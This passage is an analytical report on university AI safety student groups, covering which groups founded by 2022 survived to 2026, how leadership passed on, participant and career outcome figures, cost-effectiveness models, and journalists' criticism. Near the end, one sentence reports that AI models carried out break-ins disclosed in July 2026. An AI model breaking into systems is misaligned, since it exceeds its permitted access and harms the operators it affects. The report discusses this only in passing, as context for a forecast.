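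At Georgia Tech, policy also drew people from outside the university. In autumn 2025, 38 of the 94 policy applicants were not students, compared with 29 of the 150 technical applicants. Over the year, policy cohorts kept about 85% of their members to the end, and technical cohorts kept about 50%. Harvard and MIT saw a similar gap in retention in 2022, and they also had far fewer policy students than technical ones.

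A broader audience has more varied interests. Northwestern's governance fellowship covers topics from preventing AI-enabled coups to copyright law. Someone who joins to discuss copyright may never become concerned about catastrophic risk. Organizers face much the same problem with technical courses, where someone who joins to learn machine learning may ignore the safety part.

Options after the introductory course differ more. A technical student can go on to ARENA, a supervised project and then an outside programme such as MATS. Policy students have fewer established next steps, and groups have had to create their own. Yale's club was piloting policy research groups in 2025. The founder of a club solely for AI policy at George Washington University, near the White House, describes site visits and a writing fellowship in *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*.

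Some technical programmes have also begun to cater for people who want careers outside research. Oxford's summer 2026 bootcamp taught a compressed version of ARENA to future researchers and had a separate stream for people interested in other jobs. In *Apply for ARBOx4*, the organizers said they would be particularly excited for strong generalists to apply, because they thought non-research careers were probably underrated.

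## Which groups outlasted their founders: tracing the groups of 2022

Students leave university after a few years, so a group lasts only if its organizers find successors. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often they do. The best substitute is to take the places counted in spring 2022, which were 16 universities and Mila, the Montreal institute, and look for a group at each in autumn 2026.

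Enough time has passed to test whether the groups outlasted their founders. A student who began a four-year degree in 2021 was in the first year when the organizer made the list, and normally graduated in 2025. In England, where a first degree usually takes three years, a student who started at the same time normally graduated in 2024. Almost all the undergraduates who ran groups in spring 2022 should therefore have left, so a group that is active now has usually changed leaders at least once.

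Some organizers stay longer because they take a second degree or were never undergraduates. Gabriel Mukobi finished his first degree at Stanford in June 2023, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). He was still leading Stanford AI Alignment that summer, as he moved on to a master's course. A doctoral student who started organizing in 2022 could still be doing it.

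### The seventeen entries in autumn 2026

A group counts as active if it held an event or took applications during the autumn 2026 term. Only two clearly did. MIT AI Alignment began a fellowship in the week of 28 September, and the Virginia AI Security Initiative accepted fellowship applications until 6 September. For the others, the latest dated evidence is from earlier in the year, which may only mean that they haven't updated their websites.

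| University or institute | On the list in 2022 | AI safety group in 2026 | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | EA club and AI Safety at MIT | MIT AI Alignment | September 2026 |
| Virginia | EA club | Virginia AI Security Initiative | September 2026 |
| Oxford | OxAI Safety Hub | Oxford AI Safety Initiative | Summer 2026 |
| Columbia | EA club | Columbia AI Alignment Club | Summer 2026 |
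| Cambridge | EA club | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | July 2026 |
| Georgia Tech | EA club | AI Safety Initiative | April 2026 |
| Harvard | Two EA clubs | AI Safety Student Team | March 2026 |
| Northwestern | EA club | Northwestern AI Safety | March 2026 |
| Berkeley | EA club | Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students | March 2026 |
| Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Stanford AI Alignment | March 2026 |
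| Georgetown | EA club | Georgetown AI Association | March 2026 |
| UCLA | EA club | AI Safety at UCLA | March 2026 |
| NYU | EA club | None, but the EA club continues | – |
| Warwick | EA club | None found, but there is a general AI society | – |
| Imperial | EA club | None found | – |
| LSE | EA club | None found | – |
| Mila | AI Safety at Mila | None found | – |

Twelve of the 17 (71%) have had a group this year. For most of those with a March date, the evidence is a rating of "active" or "very active" in the AISafety.com directory, *In-person AI safety communities*.

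None of the 12 groups has the name that was on the list. In most cases the organizer had listed an EA club, and students founded the present group separately, around that time or later. The table therefore shows that organized AI safety activity has lasted at these universities, which is a weaker result than the survival of particular clubs. Continuity is clearest at Harvard, where the AI Safety Student Team is the renamed Harvard AI Safety Team of spring 2022.

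AI safety activity at Northwestern may have lapsed for a time after early 2022, when the university's EA club ran the technical version of AGI Safety Fundamentals. An undated forum profile of the Northwestern University AI Safety Club describes plans to begin with a weekly paper discussion and grow from there, which suggests that students were starting again. By April 2025 the club had a six-week technical fellowship, advertised in *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, and it added a governance fellowship in January 2026.

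Ten of the 11 American entries have a group now, compared with two of the five English ones. If country made no difference, a gap at least this large in America's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. England's shorter degrees might explain part of the gap, but the directory may also cover America better.

The directory's omission of Imperial, LSE and Mila is weak evidence that they have no groups, because it also omits Virginia's active group. If Imperial, LSE, Mila and Warwick all had groups that nobody had listed, the total would be 16 of 17, but it seems unlikely that four groups went unnoticed.

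A more serious problem is that the 2022 list probably favoured groups that were likely to last. Its compiler included only groups they had heard of that were already running substantial programmes, and many of these were at rich and famous universities. Two students who started a reading group at a small college in 2023 and gave up a year later might have left only a dead link. The survival rate for AI safety groups in general is therefore probably lower than 71%, though nobody can say by how much.

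### New York University

In 2022, NYU's EA club received more than 40 applications for an alignment fellowship based on AGI Safety Fundamentals, with weeks left before the deadline. By late 2025, the club was advertising a general six-week course, the *NYU EA Introductory Fellowship*, that covered AI safety alongside global health, animal welfare and climate change. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative included NYU in its July 2026 list of universities without a group.

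The EA club has survived, but its AI safety programme seems to have ended. It isn't clear whether NYU students ever had a separate AI safety club. No public account gives the date of the last alignment fellowship or the reason it ended. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation for 2022, given the applications. The organizers may have graduated, run out of time or decided to return to a wider range of causes, but nothing on record supports any of these explanations.

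NYU does have a research group in the field, the Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term dangers of highly capable language models. Its leaders include the professors Sam Bowman and He He. NYU (2026) announced in July that it had joined a Microsoft programme for outside testers and received a $25,000 gift. Some students who would once have joined a club may now go straight to a research group like this one, but research groups don't usually offer an introductory course to anyone who signs up.

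### Southern California and Pennsylvania

The University of Southern California (USC) was not on the spring 2022 list because its group started that autumn. One of its founders commented on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that the group faced many of the same challenges as the two in Boston. The founder wondered whether an hour a week or less from a senior researcher would be enough to support student projects.

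The directory listed USC's group as semi-active in March 2026, but in July the Seeding Initiative listed the university as having no group. The group may have closed in between, or the initiative may not have counted a group that was doing so little. Either way, it had declined since its promising first term, and its organizers have not said publicly why.

The university now has some of the senior researchers that the founder was looking for. In March 2026, USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* reported that three engineering professors, Paria Rashidinejad, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Stephen Tu, had received $400,000 from Coefficient Giving. They plan to redesign how developers train models so that unsafe behaviour is less likely to arise, instead of fixing each problem as it appears. The grant could help anyone who wants to revive the group, but it came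 more than three years after the group began and is no evidence about what went wrong.

The University of Pennsylvania, also missing from the 2022 list, has the best-documented lapse. Its old group, Safe AI @ Penn, was strong. The group's activity log includes three papers accepted at major conferences in 2024 and a technique from a member's paper that programmers added to llama.cpp, widely used software for running language models. Jan Kirchner, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke to the group that April, and Leonard Tang, a co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs, spoke in November.

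Hazem, one of the two students restarting the group, wrote that it had been "quite active until late 2024". Both were about to begin their second year, so they had presumably arrived in autumn 2025, when the group had already been quiet for most of a year, and had never belonged to an active group on their own campus. In the log, the three papers are credited to only three students. Losing a few such people could badly weaken a group of this kind, but it is only a guess that this happened at Pennsylvania.

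If the Pennsylvania group had already stopped by March 2026, when the directory still rated it semi-active, some of the other March ratings may be out of date too. This matters most for Stanford, Georgetown and UCLA, where the rating is the main evidence of activity in 2026.

### How surviving groups changed hands

Georgia Tech's handover is the best documented. The university's news service reported in April 2026 that Gaurav Sett, who founded the AI Safety Initiative in 2022, was now a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy. The co-directors were Rocio Perales Valdes, a second-year student, and Yixiong Hao, a third-year. They would normally have entered the university in 2024 and 2023, after Sett started the group.

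Hao was already co-director in 2024–25. Parv, who wrote that year's report with Hao, has since left and become chief of staff at METR. So the leaders haven't all changed at once, and if the present co-directors graduate on time, Perales Valdes will still have a year left when Hao leaves. The group can also choose its next director from its ten-member executive board.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative looks for new organizers every semester by inviting promising graduates of its introductory fellowship to apply. A batch of applicants then does a two-week trial, and the organizers keep those who finish tasks quickly, work well with others and put in substantial time. They think they learn far more from the trial than they could from applications and interviews.

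Each new organizer is paired with an experienced one, and the two meet for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Newcomers start with tasks such as maintaining financial spreadsheets and handling application logistics. This frees senior organizers to spend time with members and means more than one person knows how the group works.

Chance and friendship still play a large part in who gets involved. Parv became an organizer within about a week of having dinner with Hao. Another member, Andrew, joined through a friendship with Hao and a conversation over pizza with a different organizer. Hao features in all three success stories the group offers to show the value of one-to-one meetings, so the next handover may be its hardest.

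Stanford's group is much less well documented. Mukobi had left by about spring 2024, and the directory rated Stanford AI Alignment as active two years later. Other people must have run it in the meantime, but there is little public information about who they were or how they took over.

At Harvard and MIT, the organizers named poor task management among their mistakes in autumn 2022. They didn't always know who was doing what, which caused stress and duplicated work. A group in that state would be hard to hand over, because the people leaving could not tell their successors exactly what needed doing. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was hiring by the end of that term, so the students soon had a permanent organization behind them. Both student groups are still among the most active, though they also had money, offices and a strong reputation to pass on.

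The Oxford and Cambridge groups have used paid staff for continuity. In spring 2026, Juliana Eberschlag, the programme manager at Oxford, co-hosted several events on the Oxford AI Safety Initiative calendar, including a pub social and drop-in sessions for students applying to summer programmes. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge hub £164,884 for salaries, events and other costs, according to its grant record. Hannah Erlebach stopped running the hub in 2023, but in 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute advertised the fifth round of the hub's MARS research programme, with more than 20 projects.

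Virginia's group came later than the others. Its founder, Jason Chin, was co-leading the Seeding Initiative by July 2026, and the group was still recruiting that August. It isn't clear whether Chin still helps to run it, so the handover may be incomplete. Virginia also benefited from the example of Georgia Tech's group. A commenter on that group's retrospective remembered constantly citing the group as the "gold standard" for what students at a university like Virginia could build.

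### Organizers who leave early

The 2024 organizers' guide describes succession planning as a significant challenge, a claim that its compilers were confident in but that organizers did not vote on. Succession is difficult partly because the groups try to move their ablest members into AI safety jobs, and those members are often the organizers. Georgia Tech's group reported that more than 15 members had obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles since its previous update.

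A few students leave before they graduate. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on the post by Yixiong and Parv, said that three students there had dropped out. The organizer suggested that people who expect powerful AI very soon, and are most serious about influencing it, tend to drop out. Groups can't plan for these departures the way they can for graduations, which they know about years ahead.

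The groups at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Cambridge have all survived the loss of a founder, so that loss does not by itself end a group. A group can also stop without losing its founder. At Uppsala, the original organizer ran out of time, and the group seems to have lacked a second person who could take over. The directory also marks student groups at Würzburg and Waterloo as inactive but lists no reason.

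### Recruiting successors early

When a group starts looking for successors late, new organizers have little time to learn from the old ones. In a four-year degree, a first-year student who takes the fellowship in autumn and begins organizing in spring could continue for up to three and a half years, compared with a year and a half for a third-year student.

Yixiong and Parv valued first-years partly for these extra years, but still planned to advertise less to undergraduates in 2025–26 and put more effort into graduate students. Organizers who believe that powerful AI is close may think this is worthwhile, but they could run short of leaders if they take it too far. Doctoral students stay longer than master's students, so they would be a good compromise if groups could recruit more of them.

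The evidence from the 2022 groups weakly supports recruiting leaders early. Both of Georgia Tech's co-directors held the post by their second year. There is no comparable information about the leaders of the groups that lapsed, so those groups may have recruited just as early.

### Transition documents

Yixiong and Parv devoted a section of their post to transition documents, which are written instructions for the next organizers, and asked other groups why they didn't have them. They recommended how-to guides for repeated tasks, directories of contacts, and posts like their own that pass on what organizers otherwise learn only by experience. They argued that the handover was worth spending time on because a group would probably achieve more after its current organizers left than while they were there.

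This advice is sensible and easy to follow. A guide to booking rooms or getting a message onto the right mailing list could save a new organizer days of work. A list of friendly professors would be even more useful, because finding them might otherwise take a year. But the documents help only after a group has found a successor.

Written guidance from founders goes out of date, so successors can't always rely on it. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* summarized the model and lessons of Oxford's first group and linked to a longer public document with recommendations. The group's founders later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and had changed their objectives significantly, and they made the longer document private.

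The 2022 groups cannot show whether such documents help, because groups rarely say whether they have them. Yixiong and Parv's question suggests that many groups had none in 2025, which would mean a good number have survived without them.

### Professors and paid staff

Professors can stay at a university for decades, so ties with faculty should help a group continue after its students graduate. The Georgia Tech group has a few faculty advisers, and its meetings with professors helped it get a free conference room for fellowships and work sessions. The dean of computing has also given the go-ahead for a proposed research centre on AI safety.

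But having interested professors on campus is not enough. NYU has the Alignment Research Group, USC has three newly funded professors, and Pennsylvania has a research centre on trustworthy AI, yet all three universities were on the Seeding Initiative's list in July. Professors who supervise research may not want to recruit facilitators or order food, and perhaps shouldn't be expected to. Being able to keep a university room from year to year may help a group survive more than having a professor who shares its concerns.

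The case for paid staff is somewhat stronger. By the end of 2022, four of the 17 entries (Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT) had their own full-time staff or were getting them through a parent organization. All four still have groups, and the directory rates them all as very active. Eight of the other 13 entries have groups, and four of those (Columbia, Berkeley, UCLA and Georgia Tech) have the same rating.

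With so few groups, this could easily be luck. If staff made no difference, four entries picked at random from the 17 would all have survived about 21% of the time. Funders also tend to pay for staff where a group already looks promising, and these four universities would have had plenty of capable students anyway. Staff probably do help, particularly in England, where the only two groups on the list known to have survived both had them. They aren't essential, though, since some American groups survived without them.

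Some organizers of the groups without staff probably received stipends from Open Philanthropy before it stopped offering them to undergraduates. Most of the groups from 2022 had changed leaders at least once while undergraduates could still be paid. Students who founded groups in 2025 or later will usually have to find undergraduates willing to take over without pay.

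## What the groups produce: participation figures and career surveys

A group can survive several changes of leadership without affecting what its members do after university. Organizers have many figures on who takes part in programmes, a few on who plans to work in AI safety, and very few on who is working in it years later. These three outcomes are easy to confuse.

### Fifteen people with plans

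Of the 33 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals with Georgia Tech's EA club in spring 2022, about 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. About 30 of the 33 were new to the club, so roughly 12 or more of those 15 were people its usual activities had not reached.

Some participants already knew about AI safety from online forums or Robert Miles' YouTube videos. Nobody reported how many of the 15 had the same plans before the course, so it may have changed the minds of all of them or only a few.

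There is no published follow-up either. Any undergraduates among the 15 should have graduated by now, so a few hours of searching online would probably show how many work in the field. Gaurav Sett, who founded the separate AI Safety Initiative, is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. But it isn't clear whether Sett took the course, and a group's founder is not a typical participant.

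### Under 20% and over 90%

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative ran 16 cohorts in 2024–25, with 96 to 128 fellows in total. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, which would be at most about 19 to 26 people. But more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members were former fellows.

Both percentages can be true because the first is a share of fellows and the second is a share of engaged members. Suppose 20 of 112 fellows became engaged members, along with two people who never took the fellowship. Then 18% of fellows became engaged, and 91% of engaged members (20 of 22) had been fellows. The real figures don't fit together this neatly because some engaged members took the fellowship in earlier years.

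The 90% figure doesn't show that the fellowship made people committed. If organizers send nearly every newcomer to the fellowship, nearly every engaged member will have taken it, including those who were already determined to work on AI safety when they arrived. At MIT, where members normally have to complete the fellowship first, the figure must be close to 100% whether or not the fellowship affects their commitment.

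Georgia Tech's organizers also gained members through a track on testing language models that they ran at the university's main AI hackathon. About half of the people who submitted a project later took the fellowship or became engaged members. This share is much higher than the fellowship's own rate, but it counts people who went no further than the fellowship and excludes hackathon participants who didn't finish a project.

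### From applications to jobs

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative published enough figures for 2025–26 to compare several stages.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applications to the fellowships | 359 |
| Accepted | About 169 |
| Still attending at the end | About 100 |
| Active members | 50–100 |
| Obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles | More than 15 |

The third figure is an estimate based on the group's rough retention rates for its technical and policy cohorts. Dividing 15 by 100 does not give the share of those who finished who found work in the field, because many of the 15 probably joined in earlier years and some people may have applied in both terms.

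The count of 15 also combines jobs with temporary training. The group's list of placements includes METR and Meta's alignment team, but also MATS and several other fellowships, after which people still have to find a job. It also includes the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, where the work may not concern AI safety. The organizers don't say how many people have permanent jobs.

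Some members were already well advanced in research before the group helped them. Glenn Matlin was a doctoral student with his own research when the organizers met him. He is now in the extension phase of MATS and starting an organization to study how training data shapes the personas of language models. Matlin told Georgia Tech's news service that research he pulled together during the fellowship had helped him apply to MATS, so the group deserves some credit for that.

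Publications are also a loose measure. Members published 13 papers at top conferences in two years, on subjects including AI security and algorithmic transparency, but the research students find through the group isn't always about safety. Ishan Khire joined as a first-year student, and the connections he made led to a project with a faculty member on predicting protein structures.

### What Kairos and MATS know about their alumni

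Kairos has counted about 80 past participants, across all its programmes, in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for each person's current job, and staff checked the results by hand. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on who chooses to reply. Kairos considers the count conservative.

The 80 all took part in a Kairos programme, but they were not necessarily members of student groups. SPAR, the largest of the programmes, takes people from anywhere, and Pathfinder supports the organizers of groups rather than their members. A student who took a fellowship at a Pathfinder-funded club and then joined METR would be counted only if they had also been in a Kairos programme. Kairos doesn't break the figure down by programme or say how many people it searched for. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round.

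In a 2025 survey answered by 123 MATS alumni, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each recent cohort reported working at an AI safety organization. The written summary of the same results gives the share as "50–80%+" without explaining the difference. According to the summary, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results should be treated as an upper bound. The published results don't show how many alumni had belonged to a student group.

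A MATS director ranked AI safety student groups sixth among the main sources of applicants in one round. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, AI Safety Fundamentals courses, the forum LessWrong, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Only about a fifth of recent MATS participants were undergraduates. The ranking may understate the groups' role, since an organizer urging a member to apply could count as a personal recommendation.

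Adding these programmes' successes together would count many people more than once. Parv, for example, went from organizing at Georgia Tech to the Astra Fellowship, a programme at Constellation in Berkeley, and then to a job at METR. The student group and Astra could each fairly list Parv as a success.

### The 2023 career survey

In its appeal for new founders, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey as showing that university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. The main public account of the survey is Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds university groups, and the team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

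The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers, so some weren't yet working on catastrophic risks but were likely to. The team asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their career path, without giving them options to choose from.

| Influence | Named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
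| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| MATS, under its earlier name | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |

University groups came first, but three quarters of respondents didn't name one. The table doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups, and most of the 82 probably meant EA groups. According to Bergal, the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and in spring 2022 only three or four universities had a dedicated AI safety club. Bergal thinks many more people came to the field through EA before 2023 than since.

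The survey is therefore good evidence that student groups can influence careers, but it mostly covers an earlier kind of group, the EA club. AI safety clubs copied much of the EA clubs' format, so they could well have similar effects. But members of an EA club might spend years there before choosing a cause, and an eight-week technical fellowship may not influence people as deeply.

How the respondents were recruited is a bigger problem than the sample's size. The team found them ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruitment and training, so people who had been through such programmes were probably overrepresented. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a funder of the programmes. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

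Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organization that the team funded. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses this result to argue that the field would have grown much less without deliberate efforts to build it. 80,000 Hours has an interest in that conclusion because it was the second most common answer, but it also attributes part of the growth to advanced language models, which made far more people curious about AI.

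Like Georgia Tech's 90% figure, the survey covers only people who had already succeeded, so it can't show what share of group members reach the field. The 82 people in the sample would be about 8% of members if their groups had 1,000 members in total, but less than 1% if the groups had 10,000.

Bergal also published accounts from nine people she chose herself, all now doing work she admires. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research joined the Harvard AI Safety Team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. He met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, and thought a single conversation there had probably led to his job. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, said Harvard organizers had kept pushing him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving thought the people around Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had sped her up by perhaps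 six months.

These accounts show more clearly than the percentages how a club can affect a career. Friends make an unusual choice seem normal, and organizers notice when someone is about to drift away. But by Brewer's estimate, Oxford would get credit for six months of extra work rather than a whole career, at least for that step.

### A 2023 estimate of value for money

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published in July 2023, estimated what a student group produces in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

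In the report's simple example of the calculation, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would start in two years and work until year 60. Without the programme, they would do the same amount of research on topics with no relevance to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years on average, and the ten add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

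The full model replaces these inputs with more detailed ones. It uses a hypothetical student group based on those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with a budget of $350,000. That is about seven times what Kairos could spend on the average group in 2026, so the result doesn't apply to a typical group.

| Adjustments included so far | Research years added by the group |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 |
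| Chances of different research careers | 170 |
| Ability, and relevance of the research | 980 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, and a discount for later research | 50 |

The student group's fifty research years for $350,000 work out to about 140 per million dollars. Undergraduate research stipends did better, at 340, as did paying an exceptionally able scientist to work on safety for a year, at 170. The group did much better than paying a doctoral student (35), an online summer course (19) or the Atlas Fellowship for high school students (4.7).

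The result depends most on how relevant students' later research is to safety. In the model, some topics have no safety value and others are up to 100 times as valuable as adversarial robustness, so a small change in the chance that a student switches topics changes the result a lot. Two plausible views about relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

The discount for later research matters almost as much. In the model, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about 11% as much as work done today. At a rate of 30%, which the report also describes as plausible, it would count for about 3% as much. The group ranks joint last among the four student programmes at very low discount rates but first at very high ones, because some of its members are doctoral students who will produce research soon.

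Many of the inputs were quick guesses by people who had run such programmes, which staff later adjusted. The Center for AI Safety commissioned the models and warned that it didn't necessarily endorse all the numbers. A commenter asked which inputs came from evidence such as participant surveys and which from the centre's own opinions. Knowing this would have made the model much easier to judge. The model also counts only technical research, so it leaves out the work of a policy fellow who later drafts a good law.

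Such figures depend heavily on assumptions. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, costs about $30,000 per new researcher. A commenter on the assessment assumed that each researcher would produce ten quality-adjusted years, which gives 333 per million dollars, more than twice the student group's figure. Assuming five years instead would lower the camp's figure to 167, only slightly above the student group's.

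Assuming that members will have long research careers is also less safe than it was in 2023. One commenter on Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Others replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year and that much of it isn't research. If so, a group's value depends more on what its members do soon after joining than on what they do over the following decades.

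### Would they have entered the field anyway?

The example above assumes that none of the students would have done anything useful for safety without the programme. If half of them would have entered the field anyway, the benefit is half as large. This difficulty, usually called the counterfactual problem, affects every placement figure.

Georgia Tech's experience suggests that selection effects are a serious problem. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative found that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in AI safety, had expressed interest in the subject early on. An organizer commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post estimated that fewer than 5% of new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. People like these are the most likely to succeed whether or not a group helps them.

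Outside events are also bringing in more people now. Kairos reports that many applicants to its programmes say recent news, such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, first interested them in AI safety. Kairos still attributes a large share of its 80 placements mainly to its own work, partly because many of the people had not taken part in any other AI safety programme. But someone who had decided to change careers after reading the news might have joined another programme if Kairos had not been available.

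Groups could at least ask their alumni better questions. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* asked alumni whether the programme had made an outcome happen sooner, made it better, or made it possible. The founders of Cadenza Labs, a research organization, answered that it probably would not have existed in any form without the programme. These answers are more useful than a list of employers, but people can't really know what they would have done otherwise, and they may overstate the effect of a programme they enjoyed.

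A lottery would give a much better answer. When a fellowship has more suitable applicants than places, organizers could draw lots, then check three years later what the people admitted and the people turned away are doing. Georgia Tech's organizers already think that chance plays a large part in their selection, so they would lose little by drawing lots for borderline cases. Applicants who missed out could still go to talks or take a course online, so the comparison would measure what the fellowship adds to those alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know. But groups couldn't offer the rejected applicants places the following term, because that would soon leave no comparison group.

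No single group has enough applicants to compare its fellows with those who missed out. If 10% of those who missed out later entered the field, compared with 20% of fellows, the study would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fellows' rate were 15%, it would need nearly 700 of each. Kairos works with enough groups to combine their results, and it already has a method for finding out where people work.

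The Seeding Initiative could run a similar test with whole universities. It has a list of 36 priority schools without a group, and could randomly pick half of them to search for founders first. News about AI would reach students at all 36, so it couldn't explain a later difference between the halves. The test would be slow, and with so few schools it would detect only a large effect. But it would include students who never apply for a fellowship but become interested through a friend.

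## What journalists and outside scholars found

Organizers mostly write about how to run their groups well, while journalists and academics have been more interested in whether the groups' ideas have had enough scrutiny and what else the students might have worked on.

The best-known outside account is Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 article for the Washington Post, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. It centres on Stanford and quotes six people: Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, who taught a first-year class there on preventing human extinction; Gabriel Mukobi, who had founded the student group; Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI; Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton; and Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. Tiku also drew on Mukobi's founding plan and his emails to students. She may have interviewed other student leaders, but she didn't quote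 any, so her description of what "many" of them believed is hard to check.

### Donors and recruitment

Tiku wrote that wealthy technology philanthropists were recruiting students at elite universities to prioritize rogue AI over other threats. By her account, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline that included think tanks, prizes and scholarships, and had also given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. She traced the strategy to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that people could gain little status or money by working on these risks. She added that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic.

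In a comment on Lizka's forum post about the article, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy accepted the half-billion figure as a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, if it included effective altruism and existential risk work that was only partly about AI. But he said less than 5% had gone to student activities, which would be under $25 million. He put a typical group's budget at about $7,500, mostly for food, books and a retreat, and said most organizers received far less than the pay and expenses described in the article. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, pointed out that Karnofsky's 2016 post came before the family connection to Anthropic.

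These corrections change the scale of what was reported, but Gertler didn't deny the recruiting. Open Philanthropy hoped the students would become researchers, governance experts and advocates for safer systems.

It is harder to say whether donors were recruiting students to a single view of AI. Most groups had adapted a single course by Richard Ngo, who by then worked at OpenAI. But some of the interest predated the clubs. When Edwards began helping to develop the extinction class in 2018, he expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but he soon found that some were more concerned about AI destroying humanity. Stanford had no dedicated student group for AI safety until 2022, though these students may have come across the idea through effective altruism.

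### Forums and academic review

Edwards liked the writing on the online forums where much of the movement's thinking appears. He noticed that writers revised their posts in response to comments, which worked a little like peer review, but he objected that the commenters weren't necessarily experts. He called the result an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described people building very quickly on one another's unreviewed forum posts because they felt the problem was urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

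The criticism now applies better to what students read than to the research they produce. Reading lists still mix essays with academic work, but members of Georgia Tech's group, for example, have published at top peer-reviewed conferences. Peer review of individual papers can't settle the larger argument over whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control, because a method for detecting strange behaviour in a model may be sound either way.

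Edwards had studied the military origins of AI and served on the United Nations' main climate panel. In 2023 he thought that for the next 20 or 30 years AI would not be able to take over enough computers to end humanity, because too many people were involved in running them. That forecast has looked less safe since July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by AI models, though these were very far from a takeover. By the time he made the forecast, ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety, although he still considered climate change the bigger threat.

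### Present-day harms

Gebru told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and the unpaid use of artists' work in models. Other sceptics, including the investor Marc Andreessen, thought that exaggerated fears would slow the technology down.

Levine replied that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response but had the same root as the more extreme risks, since in both cases AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. He also said other funders had neglected the extreme risks because they seemed speculative, as pandemics had before the coronavirus. Gertler compared the issue to climate change, saying that worrying about a large rise in sea level doesn't distract people from the storms happening now.

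The two problems do share a root in the case of a biased lending algorithm, and the same testing methods might help with both. Gebru's other example, a model trained on artists' work without payment, doesn't fit, because the model may be doing exactly what its developer wanted. The same is true of AI surveillance, one of the problems Edwards called "ultraserious".

The argument that AI safety is neglected has also weakened. Ahmed observed on Overthink that 80,000 Hours had recommended the field partly because so few people worked on it, which was no longer true because so much money had since come in. Organizers now tend to make a narrower argument. Yixiong Hao, co-director of the group at Georgia Tech, told the university's news service in 2026 that market incentives lead companies to neglect the risks.

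Luby replied that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. He had already reordered his lessons to help students see what he considered imminent risks. His reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the concern because of who holds it, but it doesn't address Gebru's complaint about attention. Luby and Edwards had both accepted Open Philanthropy's money for their initiative, which makes Edwards's criticism more striking and Luby's support a little less so.

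Nobody seems to have measured whether the groups take students away from work on present-day harms. Tiku quoted no student who had switched. Yale has separate clubs for long-term risk, technical projects and ethics, and in Vancouver, members interested in present-day harms outnumbered those most worried about extinction. Two campuses are too few to answer the question. Gebru was also talking about public debate as a whole, which a student club hardly affects.

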